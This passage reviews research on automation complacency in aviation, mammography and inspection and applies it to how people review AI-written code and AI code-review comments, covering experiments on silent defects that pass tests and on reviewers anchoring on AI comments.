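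Adding a second observer helped little. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time. The pairs missed more than that, so either their lapses coincided or each person left the watching to the other. The same reasoning applies to a rule that two people must approve a code change, if both reviewers see the same passing checks beside it.

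The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Some students were told they could verify the aid's output, some were told they must, and some were taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Neither the training nor the prompt reduced omission errors. Teaching students about the two errors reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six with the ordinary training to 2.59.

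A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong instruction arrives at a definite moment, which reminds a trained person to check it. When an aid fails to announce something, there is no such reminder, so the person has to remember to check on their own. The word "Verify" could hardly have helped with omissions, since it appeared only when the aid announced something.

In 2023 Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch studied effort more directly in an experiment on industrial inspection. They had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected, with the defects it found marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working after it found 3.3 of these on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

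Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high, but the people who followed the robot saw less. The researchers suggest that these people kept up the physical search but put less thought into it. That fits social loafing better than attention moving to another task, because there was no other task. The number of lines viewed and the time spent can therefore make a code review look more thorough than it was.

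### Silence as evidence

A person can also look carefully, see something odd, and decide that it can't matter because the tool didn't flag it. This isn't inattention or laziness, because the lack of a warning is usually evidence that nothing is wrong.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied a program that placed prompts on suspicious areas of a mammogram. Twenty experienced film readers judged 60 cases with the program's output, and 19 other readers judged the same cases without it. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had chosen the set so that the program failed on 20 of them. It placed no prompts on nine of those 20 and placed prompts only in the wrong area on the other eleven.

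| | Readers with the program's output | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct prompt: recalled for more tests | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with prompts only in the wrong place: recalled | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no prompts: recalled | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with no prompts: wrongly recalled | 6% | 12% |

The drop was largest where the program had marked nothing. A panel of senior readers judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on film. When those six were excluded, recall of the unprompted cancers was still lower with the program's output (33%) than without it (54%).

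The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they added the second group only after the first had done surprisingly badly. The group with the program's output also recalled somewhat fewer of the correctly prompted cancers, although that difference could be due to chance. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the readers, but probably not all of it, since the two groups had similar experience and qualifications.

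The last row of the table shows that readers recalled fewer healthy women, as well as fewer women with cancer, when they had the program's output. For the unprompted cases, excluding the invisible cancers, the signal detection formulas give a sensitivity d′ of about 1.3 without the program and 1.1 with it, and a criterion c of about 0.5 without it and 1.0 with it. The change in c alone would have lowered recall of the cancers from 54% to about 36%, which is nearly the whole drop. This suggests that readers with the program could still tell cancers from healthy tissue almost as well as without it, but required much stronger evidence before recalling anyone.

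Unfortunately, another account predicts almost the same numbers. Suppose readers simply stopped searching about four in ten of the unprompted cases and judged the rest as usual. They would then recall 33% of the cancers and 7% of the healthy cases. The results cannot separate a reader who saw a shadow and dismissed it from one who never got as far as the shadow. (The calculation also rests on only five cancers.)

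Alberdi and colleagues consider both accounts possible and have some further evidence that readers were reassured when the program flagged nothing. In an earlier trial of the same program, 50 practitioners read 180 cases both with and without it. The program made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. But when they were unsure about a healthy case without the program, they tended to move towards "no recall" with the program's output. They showed no such shift for cancers. Part of this could have happened on any second reading, because an uncertain verdict on a healthy case has more room to improve than to get worse.

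In a 2005 study, Galletta and colleagues had people correct a business letter with or without a word processor's spelling and grammar checker, which missed some errors and flagged some correct text. Without the checker, people with high verbal ability did much better than people with lower ability. With it, most of that advantage disappeared. Skilled readers have more to lose by trusting a tool when it flags nothing, since they would have caught more errors on their own. But because the checker also raised false alarms, the result mixes reliance on the absence of flags with compliance with the flags themselves. It is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of clean results than the unprompted mammograms are.

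These explanations can all be true at once, but they would call for different remedies in code review. A reviewer whose attention is on other tasks needs fewer of them. One who leaves the work to the tool may need sole responsibility for some part of the change. If the reviewer noticed the missing refund but assumed that the tests must cover it, more time or responsibility may not help, and accurate information about what the tests cover would help more.

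### When a missed fault is not complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected to the word "complacency." In a passage from their 2000 paper, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argued that using the word blames the operator, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design."

Their objection rests on how people sample information. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time. How often they should look at a gauge depends on how often it goes wrong, how much harm a missed fault does and how important the other tasks are. If a fault stays visible for ten seconds and a person glances at the gauge every 17 seconds, they will miss about 41% of faults, the same share that Skitka's aided students missed. The miss rate alone doesn't show whether 17 seconds is too long, because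 even someone who checks as often as they should will miss some faults while looking elsewhere.

A high miss rate alone does not show complacency. A researcher also has to record how often people check the system and compare that with how often they should. Deciding when a careful reading of code is worth the effort takes the same kind of calculation.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled the most efficient way to divide attention in a simulated flight with one automated task. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to existing data, people using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson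 concluded that complacency did not explain their poor monitoring.

That result counts against the usual explanation that people are slowly lulled into carelessness. But by the model's standard, they started out some way from the best strategy, so the result doesn't show that they monitored well. And if the best strategy is the same at every level of reliability, a steady record of reliability gives people no good reason to monitor differently.

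None of the experiments fully answers the objection that participants were sampling optimally. Parasuraman and colleagues recorded which faults people caught, not where they looked. Still, one of their results counts against the objection. The researchers switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes, so people had to catch every fault themselves. Those who had worked with the steady program improved but never caught up with the others. Skitka's students got course credit for taking part, with no stated penalty for missing a gauge or lapsing in tracking, so nobody can calculate how they should have divided their attention. But they watched the gauges less well without doing measurably better on the joystick.

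The circuit board experiment comes closest to showing that people check less carefully than they should, because its participants had nothing else to watch. They took their time and looked at nearly the whole board, but still missed more defects when a robot had inspected it first, so attending to something more useful can't explain the loss. Someone who thinks their behaviour was optimal would have to argue that they sensibly saved mental effort after the robot's inspection. That may be true, but unless we know how much the saved effort was worth, this argument can explain almost any result.

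Alberdi and colleagues, citing Meyer, point out that not responding when no warning appears can be worth the risk. All twenty film readers who saw the program's output had taken part in the earlier trial, where between one in twelve and one in four of the cases without prompts were cancers, depending on the set of films. In the new set, one in three were. The readers had learned from the earlier sets to take a lack of prompts as a sign that there was no cancer, which was roughly right for those sets but less so for the new one.

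Cancers are much rarer in ordinary screening than in these test sets, so a film with no prompt is far more likely to be healthy there. Even those odds would not excuse a shorter search in a test, since missing a cancer is far worse than recalling a healthy woman. They would partly excuse a reader who saw an ambiguous shadow and decided against recall because there was no prompt.

The share of cancers that the program missed had risen from about a third to two thirds. Readers could have corrected for this only if they had noticed it, and some clearly hadn't. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same proportion as before. Five found its prompts more useful than in the earlier trial, because fewer of them seemed distracting.

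## What people miss in AI-written code that passes its tests

A fault in code may show up only when someone runs the program on the right input, so the reviewer has to think of that input as well as look in the right place, whereas a pilot or someone reading an X-ray can see a fault just by looking in the right place. The most detailed evidence on how people look for such faults in code comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects.

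### An agent that was wrong in two tasks out of three

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without checking it closely. One said they didn't look at much of what a coding agent was doing "unless it is not working." Another had caught an AI citing an article that did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it." The experiment follows up both remarks by measuring how well people check when nothing seems wrong, and whether a visible failure makes them check the next task more carefully.

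The 36 participants, most of them intermediate programmers, each did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each task, they asked the agent to write one function. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in a function only after it passed automatic checks, whose contents they could not see.

Every round had three tasks. In one, the agent's code was correct. In another, it had a silent defect but passed the checks. In the third, it failed the checks and a comment explained what was wrong. The order varied between participants. After the first round, the researchers showed everyone how their three solutions had done.

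With this mix of tasks, passing the tests was poor evidence that the code was correct. The agent's first version passed in two out of three tasks and was wrong in one of those two, so half the code that passed at first was faulty. Among the Django patches that Shen and colleagues studied, about one in six that passed was wrong. Participants whose reviewing habits were sensible for ordinary work could therefore have checked too little here, although they knew that the tests covered only basic functionality.

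### Where the search stopped

Participants rarely relied on the passing tests alone, but their extra checks often could not have exposed the defect. The researchers worked out how far each case got from activity logs and messages to the agent, and used video where these were unclear.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| The person checked only in general ways | 23 |
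| The person examined a relevant kind of risk, but not the one behind the defect | 5 |
| The person produced output that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| The person fixed the defect after a relevant check | 26 |
| The person fixed the defect by another route, such as editing the code directly | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never examined any risk specific to the task. The checks people did make were general, such as rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases.

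People fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they had output that exposed it, but in only two of the other 36. The main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right test. One participant noticed that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior," so they tested that requirement themselves, and the code failed.

A failed check would have given participants something to investigate, but after a pass they had to work out for themselves what the checks had left out. They didn't do this in most of the cases they got wrong.

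### One wrong comparison sign

The defect that people found hardest to spot was a wrong comparison operator. The function should merge overlapping class times in the same room but keep back-to-back classes separate. The agent's code used `<=` instead of `<`, so it also merged classes when the second started at the exact moment the first ended.

Suppose a participant tries three pairs of classes:

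| Classes entered | Correct function | Agent's function |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–10:30 | One slot, 9:00–10:30 | One slot, 9:00–10:30 |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:30–11:30 | Two separate slots | Two separate slots |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 | Two separate slots | One slot, 9:00–11:00 |

A careful person could easily try one pair of time slots that overlap and one pair with a gap between them, see two right answers and stop. Only a third pair, in which the slots touch, exposes the defect. The faulty line may also have looked familiar, because common textbook versions of this exercise do merge slots that touch. One of the 12 people whose code had this defect fixed it.

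Nine of the 12 people who had the billing defect fixed it. Almost any test that includes a refund exposes the mistake. People spent less time on the billing task than on the room task (an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.7), but more time helps only if it leads them to a test that exposes the defect.

The overall success rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. It would be 32% without the billing task and 46% without the room task. Success rates for the other four defects were between those for these two tasks, ranging from 25% to 50%. The result shows that people often miss silent defects of this kind, but it is not a good estimate of how often reviewers miss defects in general.

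### Confidence, effort and skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. Their confidence was high whether or not they had fixed the defect, averaging 4.30 in the first round when they had and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, after they had seen their first-round results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94, so seeing the results had barely changed their confidence in faulty work.

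Participants were better at judging their own effort. When they rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, they averaged 4.14 if they had caught the defect and 3.49 if they had missed it. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and they also rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But participants gave these ratings at the end of the task, so finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

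When people fixed a defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have spent that time reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished success from failure.

Programming skill made some difference. Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of coding agents did not help. Less experienced people were no less confident in the code, even though they were less able to check it.

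People fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of cases), but the checks worked better in the second. In the first round, the output exposed the defect in 15 cases, and people recognised it in 11 of them. In the second, the output exposed the defect in 20 cases, and people recognised it in 19.

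Feedback between rounds is one likely reason for the improvement. A participant who had failed a task they thought they had passed said the failure suggested "there might be a trap in the questions," so they checked more thoroughly afterwards. That was sensible, given how often the agent was wrong. But practice could also explain the improvement, since no group did the second round without feedback. Even if feedback was the cause, reviewers at work seldom learn within the hour that they have approved a faulty change.

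### After a visible failure

A visible failure might have had a similar effect by reminding people that the agent makes mistakes. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time, until a success restores their trust. They call the evidence suggestive because only six participants had a correct task in between.

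That reading has a further problem. When the silent defect came before that round's visible failure, participants fixed it in 39% of cases. If a failure gave a boost that quickly wore off, people should have returned to about that rate, or roughly four of the 11 cases. They did much worse, while the group that had just seen a failure did only moderately better. The six people may have been weaker at the task, or tired, since their silent defect always came last in the round.

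The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent. The two groups together fixed 13 of 35 defects, or 37%, but the paper reports 40% for silent defects after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group fixed 2 of 11, and a simple test on the counts would no longer find a significant difference (p of about 0.14). This experiment therefore gives the idea little support, though it is plausible and worth testing on more people.

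The paper reports that participants readily identified the visible failures, but gives no success rate for them. This is unsurprising, because a comment described what was wrong and participants could not hand in the work until the checks passed. The visible defects were also much cruder than the silent ones. In the room task, for example, the function returned nothing instead of a list of classes. Most people would probably have noticed that without any checks, so comparing visible and silent defects can't show how much the checks affected participants.

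### How much the pass contributed

Everyone in the experiment worked with the checks, so the effect of the pass itself remains unknown. One participant said that when the example tests and the compulsory checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." This suggests that the pass made at least one person review the code less carefully. It doesn't show how many others reasoned the same way, and most people might have missed the back-to-back classes anyway.

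The paper also doesn't report how often people "fixed" correct code, so they may have done better in the second round partly because they were more willing to object to anything.

Conditions at work also differ in ways that could shift the results in either direction. Reviewers can usually open the tests and see what they cover, which these participants could not do, and they have more to lose. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more in serious work. But the functions were short and came with a complete list of requirements, which reviewers of large pull requests rarely have.

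### How programmers treat a pass at work

Interviews show that some experienced developers rely on passing tests instead of reviewing the code further. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 frequent users of coding agents in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. One shortcut they found was treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. One developer always has the agent run the tests and show the results, because "it's easier to review test results" than to go through the code. Developers used failed tests to decide which parts of the code to examine.

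Another developer went further, suggesting that if people took full responsibility for the test cases and made sure they captured everything the product needed, the team could treat the code as "a complete black box" and never read it. The logic is sound, but it makes review depend entirely on the tests. Someone would have to notice that no test covers back-to-back classes, which most people in the experiment failed to do.

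Other developers in the study worked differently. "I read every single line," said one, who needed to explain the code in meetings where people decide how to integrate it. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues do not count how many people used each shortcut, and a count from 17 interviews, mostly from one company, would mean little. The interviews do show that trusting a passing test can be a deliberate way to save time, and that people trust it less when more is at stake.

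Scientists who write code often rely on the fact that the program runs, which is weaker evidence than a passing test. For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), researchers, mostly at American universities, described a recent task they had done with AI and how they had judged the result. Of 506 usable accounts, 53% mentioned running the code and 19% reading it. Only 2.8% mentioned a set of automated tests, and 2.0% asking another person to check.

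The figure for tests may be somewhat low, because the researchers counted answers that said only "I tested it" as running the code, and people may have done checks they did not mention. Still, 31 of the 88 people who had used AI to fix a bug mentioned no check except running the code.

Some scientists did better without any formal tests. One made two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out, and ran the code on them. This kind of check exposed defects in the experiment. But O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between the checks people reported and their confidence in their evaluation. The number of different checks had almost no correlation with confidence (0.05). Confidence was more closely related to trust in the tool (0.33) and to whether people thought they could have done the task alone (0.30).

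Continuous integration services, which build a project and run its tests whenever someone submits a change, became common well before coding agents. In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that adopted one such service and found that people discussed pull requests less afterwards. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) puts the drop at about one review comment per pull request.

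That could mean that reviewers looked less carefully once they saw that the checks had passed. But Cassee and colleagues also found that a fall in the number of updates to pull requests could not explain the drop in comments, and they conclude that developers did the same amount of work with less discussion. Before the service arrived, some comments must have pointed out that the code didn't build or asked whether anyone had run the tests. Reviewers lose nothing if a machine provides that information instead. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would need to count the faults reviewers found.

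Some evidence also points in the other direction. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018), which analysed about 578,000 automated builds, found that passed builds had the strongest association with people taking part in a review, and that projects with frequent builds had more review comments. Busy projects probably have more of both. But reviewers may also wait for a build to pass before they start reading, so that they don't waste time on code that doesn't work.

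### What reviewers say they would accept

When asked directly, most reviewers say that passing tests are not enough. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and asked matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| Answer | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
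| Runs or inspects tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Most often approves because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Most often approves after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents use tests more often for AI-written code, but fewer of them consider tests enough to approve it. These findings are consistent because a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without establishing whether the change is correct. One respondent trusted only the code itself, saying that language models "tend to be over optimistic" about their own evidence.

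Asked to tick all the ways they would verify difficult logic, only 15.0% said they would trust AI output if its tests pass. For human-written code, 52.6% ticked the matching shortcut, but that option was about trusting the author's reasoning, so the gap doesn't measure how much less people trust a test result when AI wrote the code. The 23.8% in the table is a better guide to how many would approve based on tests, and that question specified tests that cover the risky behaviour.

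The people who gave these answers may also have overstated how careful they are. Few professionals would enjoy telling a researcher that they approve code they haven't thought through, and asking about human and AI authors side by side invites people to say they treat the two differently. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports can differ from practice. They cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling a code revision as human or AI work had no clear effect on whether people accepted it. They also cite a smaller laboratory study in which people checked code more in some ways when they knew a language model had written it. So experiments provide much weaker evidence than self-reports that reviewers are stricter with AI-written code.

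The survey and the coding experiment also involved different people. More than half of the survey respondents had over seven years' experience in software development, and they described how they review other people's pull requests. Most of the experiment's participants were intermediate programmers working on code they had just asked an agent to write. Some of the apparent gap between what people say and what they do could therefore be a difference between professionals and less experienced programmers.

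But the two results conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment, people relied on the passing checks alone in only 6 of 71 cases, or 8%. Most participants could have truthfully told a survey that they don't trust AI output just because its tests pass. They looked further and still missed the defect, usually because they never examined the part of the task that contained it. A survey can't easily detect this failure, because a reviewer who reasons through every critical case they can think of would give the same answer whether or not they thought of two classes that share a boundary.

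## How an AI reviewer's comments redirect human reading

A passing test suite doesn't direct a reviewer to any particular part of the work, but an AI reviewer usually leaves comments that do. An AI review with no comments is a clean result and may lead a person to read less. If the AI flags three problems, the person may read for as long as they would have anyway, but spend most of that time around those three places. They could then miss more of the faults the AI didn't flag. Their total effort would look normal, so only a count of those missed faults would reveal the problem.

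Both situations arose in the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, where misplaced prompts did less harm than no prompts at all.

Many wrong approvals by AI code reviewers come with comments that raise a concern. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a test of three Claude models on plausible but faulty patches, counts 163 reviews that named a specific functional concern and passed the patch anyway. Another 21 only hedged, and 106 raised no concern. On its high-effort setting, the model Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. A person who read the comments as well as the verdicts would find those 16 defects described, but the comments on the other 12 patches might send them to the wrong place.

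### Reviewing with no help, some help and every answer

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI reviewer's comments affect human reviewers. Of the 29 participants, 28 were working developers and one was a former professional who had gone back to university. The researchers prepared six small programs, including a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, in both Java and Python, and planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the code. The rest were functional faults, such as a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which are base 16.

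The researchers planned for each developer to review three programs, each under a different condition. In one, they started from scratch. In another, the code already had comments from a GPT-4 review, which they could keep, edit or delete. In the third, the code had a comment on every planted issue and no other comments. The researchers wrote those comments and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told participants that they were generated automatically. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each condition.

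| | No review supplied | GPT-4 review supplied | Every planted issue supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (average) | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines with a comment, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
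| Time for the whole review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in the GPT-4 reviews. Pooling all the issues gives about 81%, so they probably discarded a larger share of the longer lists. Their final reviews were longer than those written from scratch, but both kinds contained a median of 50% of the planted issues. The GPT-4 reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers seem to have added very few.

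Most of the additional issues were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, though they agreed only loosely. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues found by unaided developers 1.8, and other issues from GPT-4 1.6. Both raters gave a low score to one GPT-4 comment that a method's logic was sound but its conditions should be explained. GPT-4 also missed the hexadecimal fault.

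Reviews typically commented on about the same number of lines in every condition, but developers who started from the same AI review tended to choose the same lines. For the Java number converter, three developers working from scratch raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three developers with the GPT-4 review raised only three such issues. A team that shows two reviewers the same AI comments may therefore get less from the second reviewer than it expects.

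Reviews with supplied comments took longer on average, although the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. When the supplied comments covered every planted issue, developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they wrote all the comments themselves. Their confidence did not differ significantly either. The assisted developers were at least as diligent as the others by the usual measures of effort.

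### Displaced search or easy finds

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased where developers looked. This would be a case of anchoring, which means starting from the first information available and adjusting too little afterwards. (Research on financial audit reports asks a similar question about the items that an auditor lists.)

Arithmetic seems to support them. Unaided developers found about half of the planted issues. If assisted developers had searched as well for the 58% that GPT-4 missed, they would have found half of those too, which, added to the 42% that GPT-4 found, makes 71%. Their actual total of 50% means they found only about 14% of what GPT-4 missed. The estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average, but the gap is large.

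The calculation assumes that the issues GPT-4 missed were no harder for people to find than the ones it found. If unaided developers instead find 90% of the issues that GPT-4 also finds but only 21% of the others, they still find 50% overall. If they then receive the GPT-4 review and search exactly as well as before, their total rises only to 54%. An experiment with 24 reviews per condition could not distinguish 54% from 50%, so the result is also compatible with no displacement.

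The paper doesn't report how often developers with and without GPT-4's review found the issues it missed. That comparison would separate the two explanations.

The line counts can't answer the question either, because a comment only marks where someone reported a problem, and a person can read a hundred lines carefully without commenting on any of them. Some of the overlap is also automatic, since two developers who keep the same seven comments have commented on the same lines no matter where else they looked.

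Developers who were given all four planted issues added an average of 5.6 others. Unaided developers reported 7.7 issues, of which roughly two were planted, leaving about 5.7 others. So four correct comments apparently did not reduce the number of other problems people found, which is some evidence against a strong displacement effect. This estimate is also rough, and a longer list like GPT-4's might have more effect.

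The experiment was too small to rule out a large benefit or a large loss from the GPT-4 review. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of finding a planted issue were almost identical with and without the review, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half the odds to about double. For an issue that half of unaided developers find, that interval would imply that between 33% and 66% of developers with the review find it.

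If the comments did displace some searching, the cause may be something other than anchoring. A developer who sees nine comments on a file may feel that the review is nearly complete. Another may intend to search the rest of the code but run out of patience after checking all nine. A shorter list might help only the second developer.

The experiment can't show whether clean AI reviews made developers less careful. Only one of the 12 GPT-4 reviews reported no issues, and too few developers worked with it. That review was of the Python stopwatch, which had four planted issues.

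### Comments that act as reminders

A comment can also make people look for something they would otherwise have ignored. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, had 85 people, mostly professional programmers, review one of two short code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the participants saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers recorded who found the other two bugs.

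In the first change, the comment was about a missing check for null, the value Java uses when there is no object. The program can crash if it tries to use null as an object. Reviewers rarely look for this mistake in a function's inputs because they assume the calling code has already checked them. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the code returned the wrong answer. Reviewers normally look for corner cases.

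| Bug that no comment pointed out | Found by people who saw the comment | Found by people who saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| First change: another missing null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: a corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: a null problem | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

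The comment on the null check made people much more likely to find the similar bug. It may even have reduced anchoring, since several people who missed that bug without the comment said they had been concentrating on the program's logic. The comment on the corner case made no significant difference, probably because people were already looking for corner cases. Half of those who saw it still said it had influenced them extremely, so people's own sense of influence is a poor guide to the comment's effect here.

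This experiment measures displacement more directly than the GPT-4 one, because it compares how often people found the same unflagged bug with and without a comment elsewhere. Reviewers who saw a comment did not find the unflagged type of bug significantly less often in either code change. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of neglected bugs without distracting them from others, and that a larger study would probably find at most a trivial drop in detection.

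The evidence that the comments acted as a reminder is much stronger than the evidence that they didn't distract people. Across both changes, 63% of people who saw a comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 71% of those who saw none. A simple 95% interval for that difference runs from about 29 points lower to 11 points higher. The 16-point drop in the first change could easily be due to chance, but it would matter if it were real.

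Participants could also see the test code, and after the review they explained why they had missed each bug. Some said they had assumed the tests covered all the corner cases, and others said the tests had led them to forget one. People can be wrong about why they missed something, especially just after being shown the answer, but these explanations suggest that the tests may have influenced where participants looked as much as the comment did.

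The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Nine comments can look like a complete review, whereas one clearly doesn't. What the comments are about probably matters too. In the billing function that ignores refunds, a comment about its handling of cancelled charges might prompt a reviewer to check every type of transaction, while nine comments about variable names would give them no reason to.

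### Extra time and where it goes

In a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, reviewers spent more time on reviews with AI-drafted patches than on reviews without them, which suggests that AI output does not simply make reviewers lazier. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*. When a reviewer at Meta comments on a change, the company's system can draft a patch that makes the requested correction.

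With the patches visible, changes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at the changes. Engineers said they felt obliged to read and check the patches before accepting a change, even though the system normally showed a patch only after it had compiled and passed the relevant tests and scans. In a second trial, Meta collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen, so reviewers had to click to see them. Neither measure then differed significantly from reviews with no AI patches, and authors still accepted the patches at a similar rate.

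This is good evidence against the general claim that AI output reduces the time people spend on review. It is weak evidence about whether AI output displaces their search for faults elsewhere, because each patch was a response to a comment the reviewer had already written, too late to affect their first reading. The researchers also did not count missed faults. The extra minutes may all have gone into checking the patches, while the rest of the code got the same attention as before, or less.

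*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes a July 2023 trial in which Google gave about half its developers a tool that posts automatic comments on coding practices. The total length of reviews, the time developers actively spent on them and the number of exchanges between author and reviewer did not change significantly. Reviewers may have ignored the comments, but the result is equally consistent with their moving some of their attention to the commented lines.

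None of these three studies found that AI comments or patches shortened reviews. But reviewers could spend the same total time while giving less of it to code without comments.

### Working with current AI reviewers

AI reviewers have improved greatly since the experiment with GPT-4, which used a one-sentence prompt. That matters because the experiment's result was close to the threshold in the earlier condition for a tool to help, m × h′ < h. GPT-4 missed about 58% of the planted issues (m), and developers with its review then missed about 86% of those (h′). This makes m × h′ about 50%, and unaided developers also missed about 50% of all planted issues (h), so developers did about as well with the AI review as without it.

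If an AI reviewer caught more than half of the planted issues and the person acted on every correct comment, the team would be better off even if the person found nothing else. Strong AI reviewers may already catch that many for some kinds of fault, in which case diverting the person's search would reduce the benefit without cancelling it. The diversion would still matter for faults that AI reviewers consistently miss, because human reading may be the only remaining chance to catch them.

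Developers who use current tools say that AI comments guide their reading. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Of those who answered questions about AI comments on the changes they review, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid, 57% said they used them to understand the change or guide their attention, and 4% said they mostly ignored them.

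Many of these developers also know that the comments are incomplete. In the survey, 54% said that the AI comments missed something important at least half the time, and 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Developers reported useful ways to deal with most of the problems in the survey, such as giving the AI reviewer instructions specific to their team, but none for overreliance.

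Some of the redirection is deliberate. In the same survey, 71% said that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as the design and purpose of a change. Several of the 24 developers interviewed said that AI tools made this possible by clearing up the small mistakes first. This division of labour makes sense if the AI reviewer catches nearly all the small mistakes. But a reviewer who is thinking about design is unlikely to notice one that the AI missed, such as a wrong comparison sign that merges back-to-back classes.

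In the survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made reviewing faster. The second figure conflicts with the times measured in the older experiments. The tools may have become better at saving time, or reviewing with them may only feel faster. The survey can't show whether quality improved, because people don't know about the faults they missed.

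Outside the laboratory, people often reject an AI reviewer's suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by human reviewers. The 16.6% isn't directly comparable to the 89% of issues that developers kept in the experiment, because keeping a comment in a review takes less commitment than changing the code. The low adoption rate also doesn't rule out that AI comments displace people's own search for problems, since a reviewer who rejects a bad suggestion has still spent time on the line it concerned.

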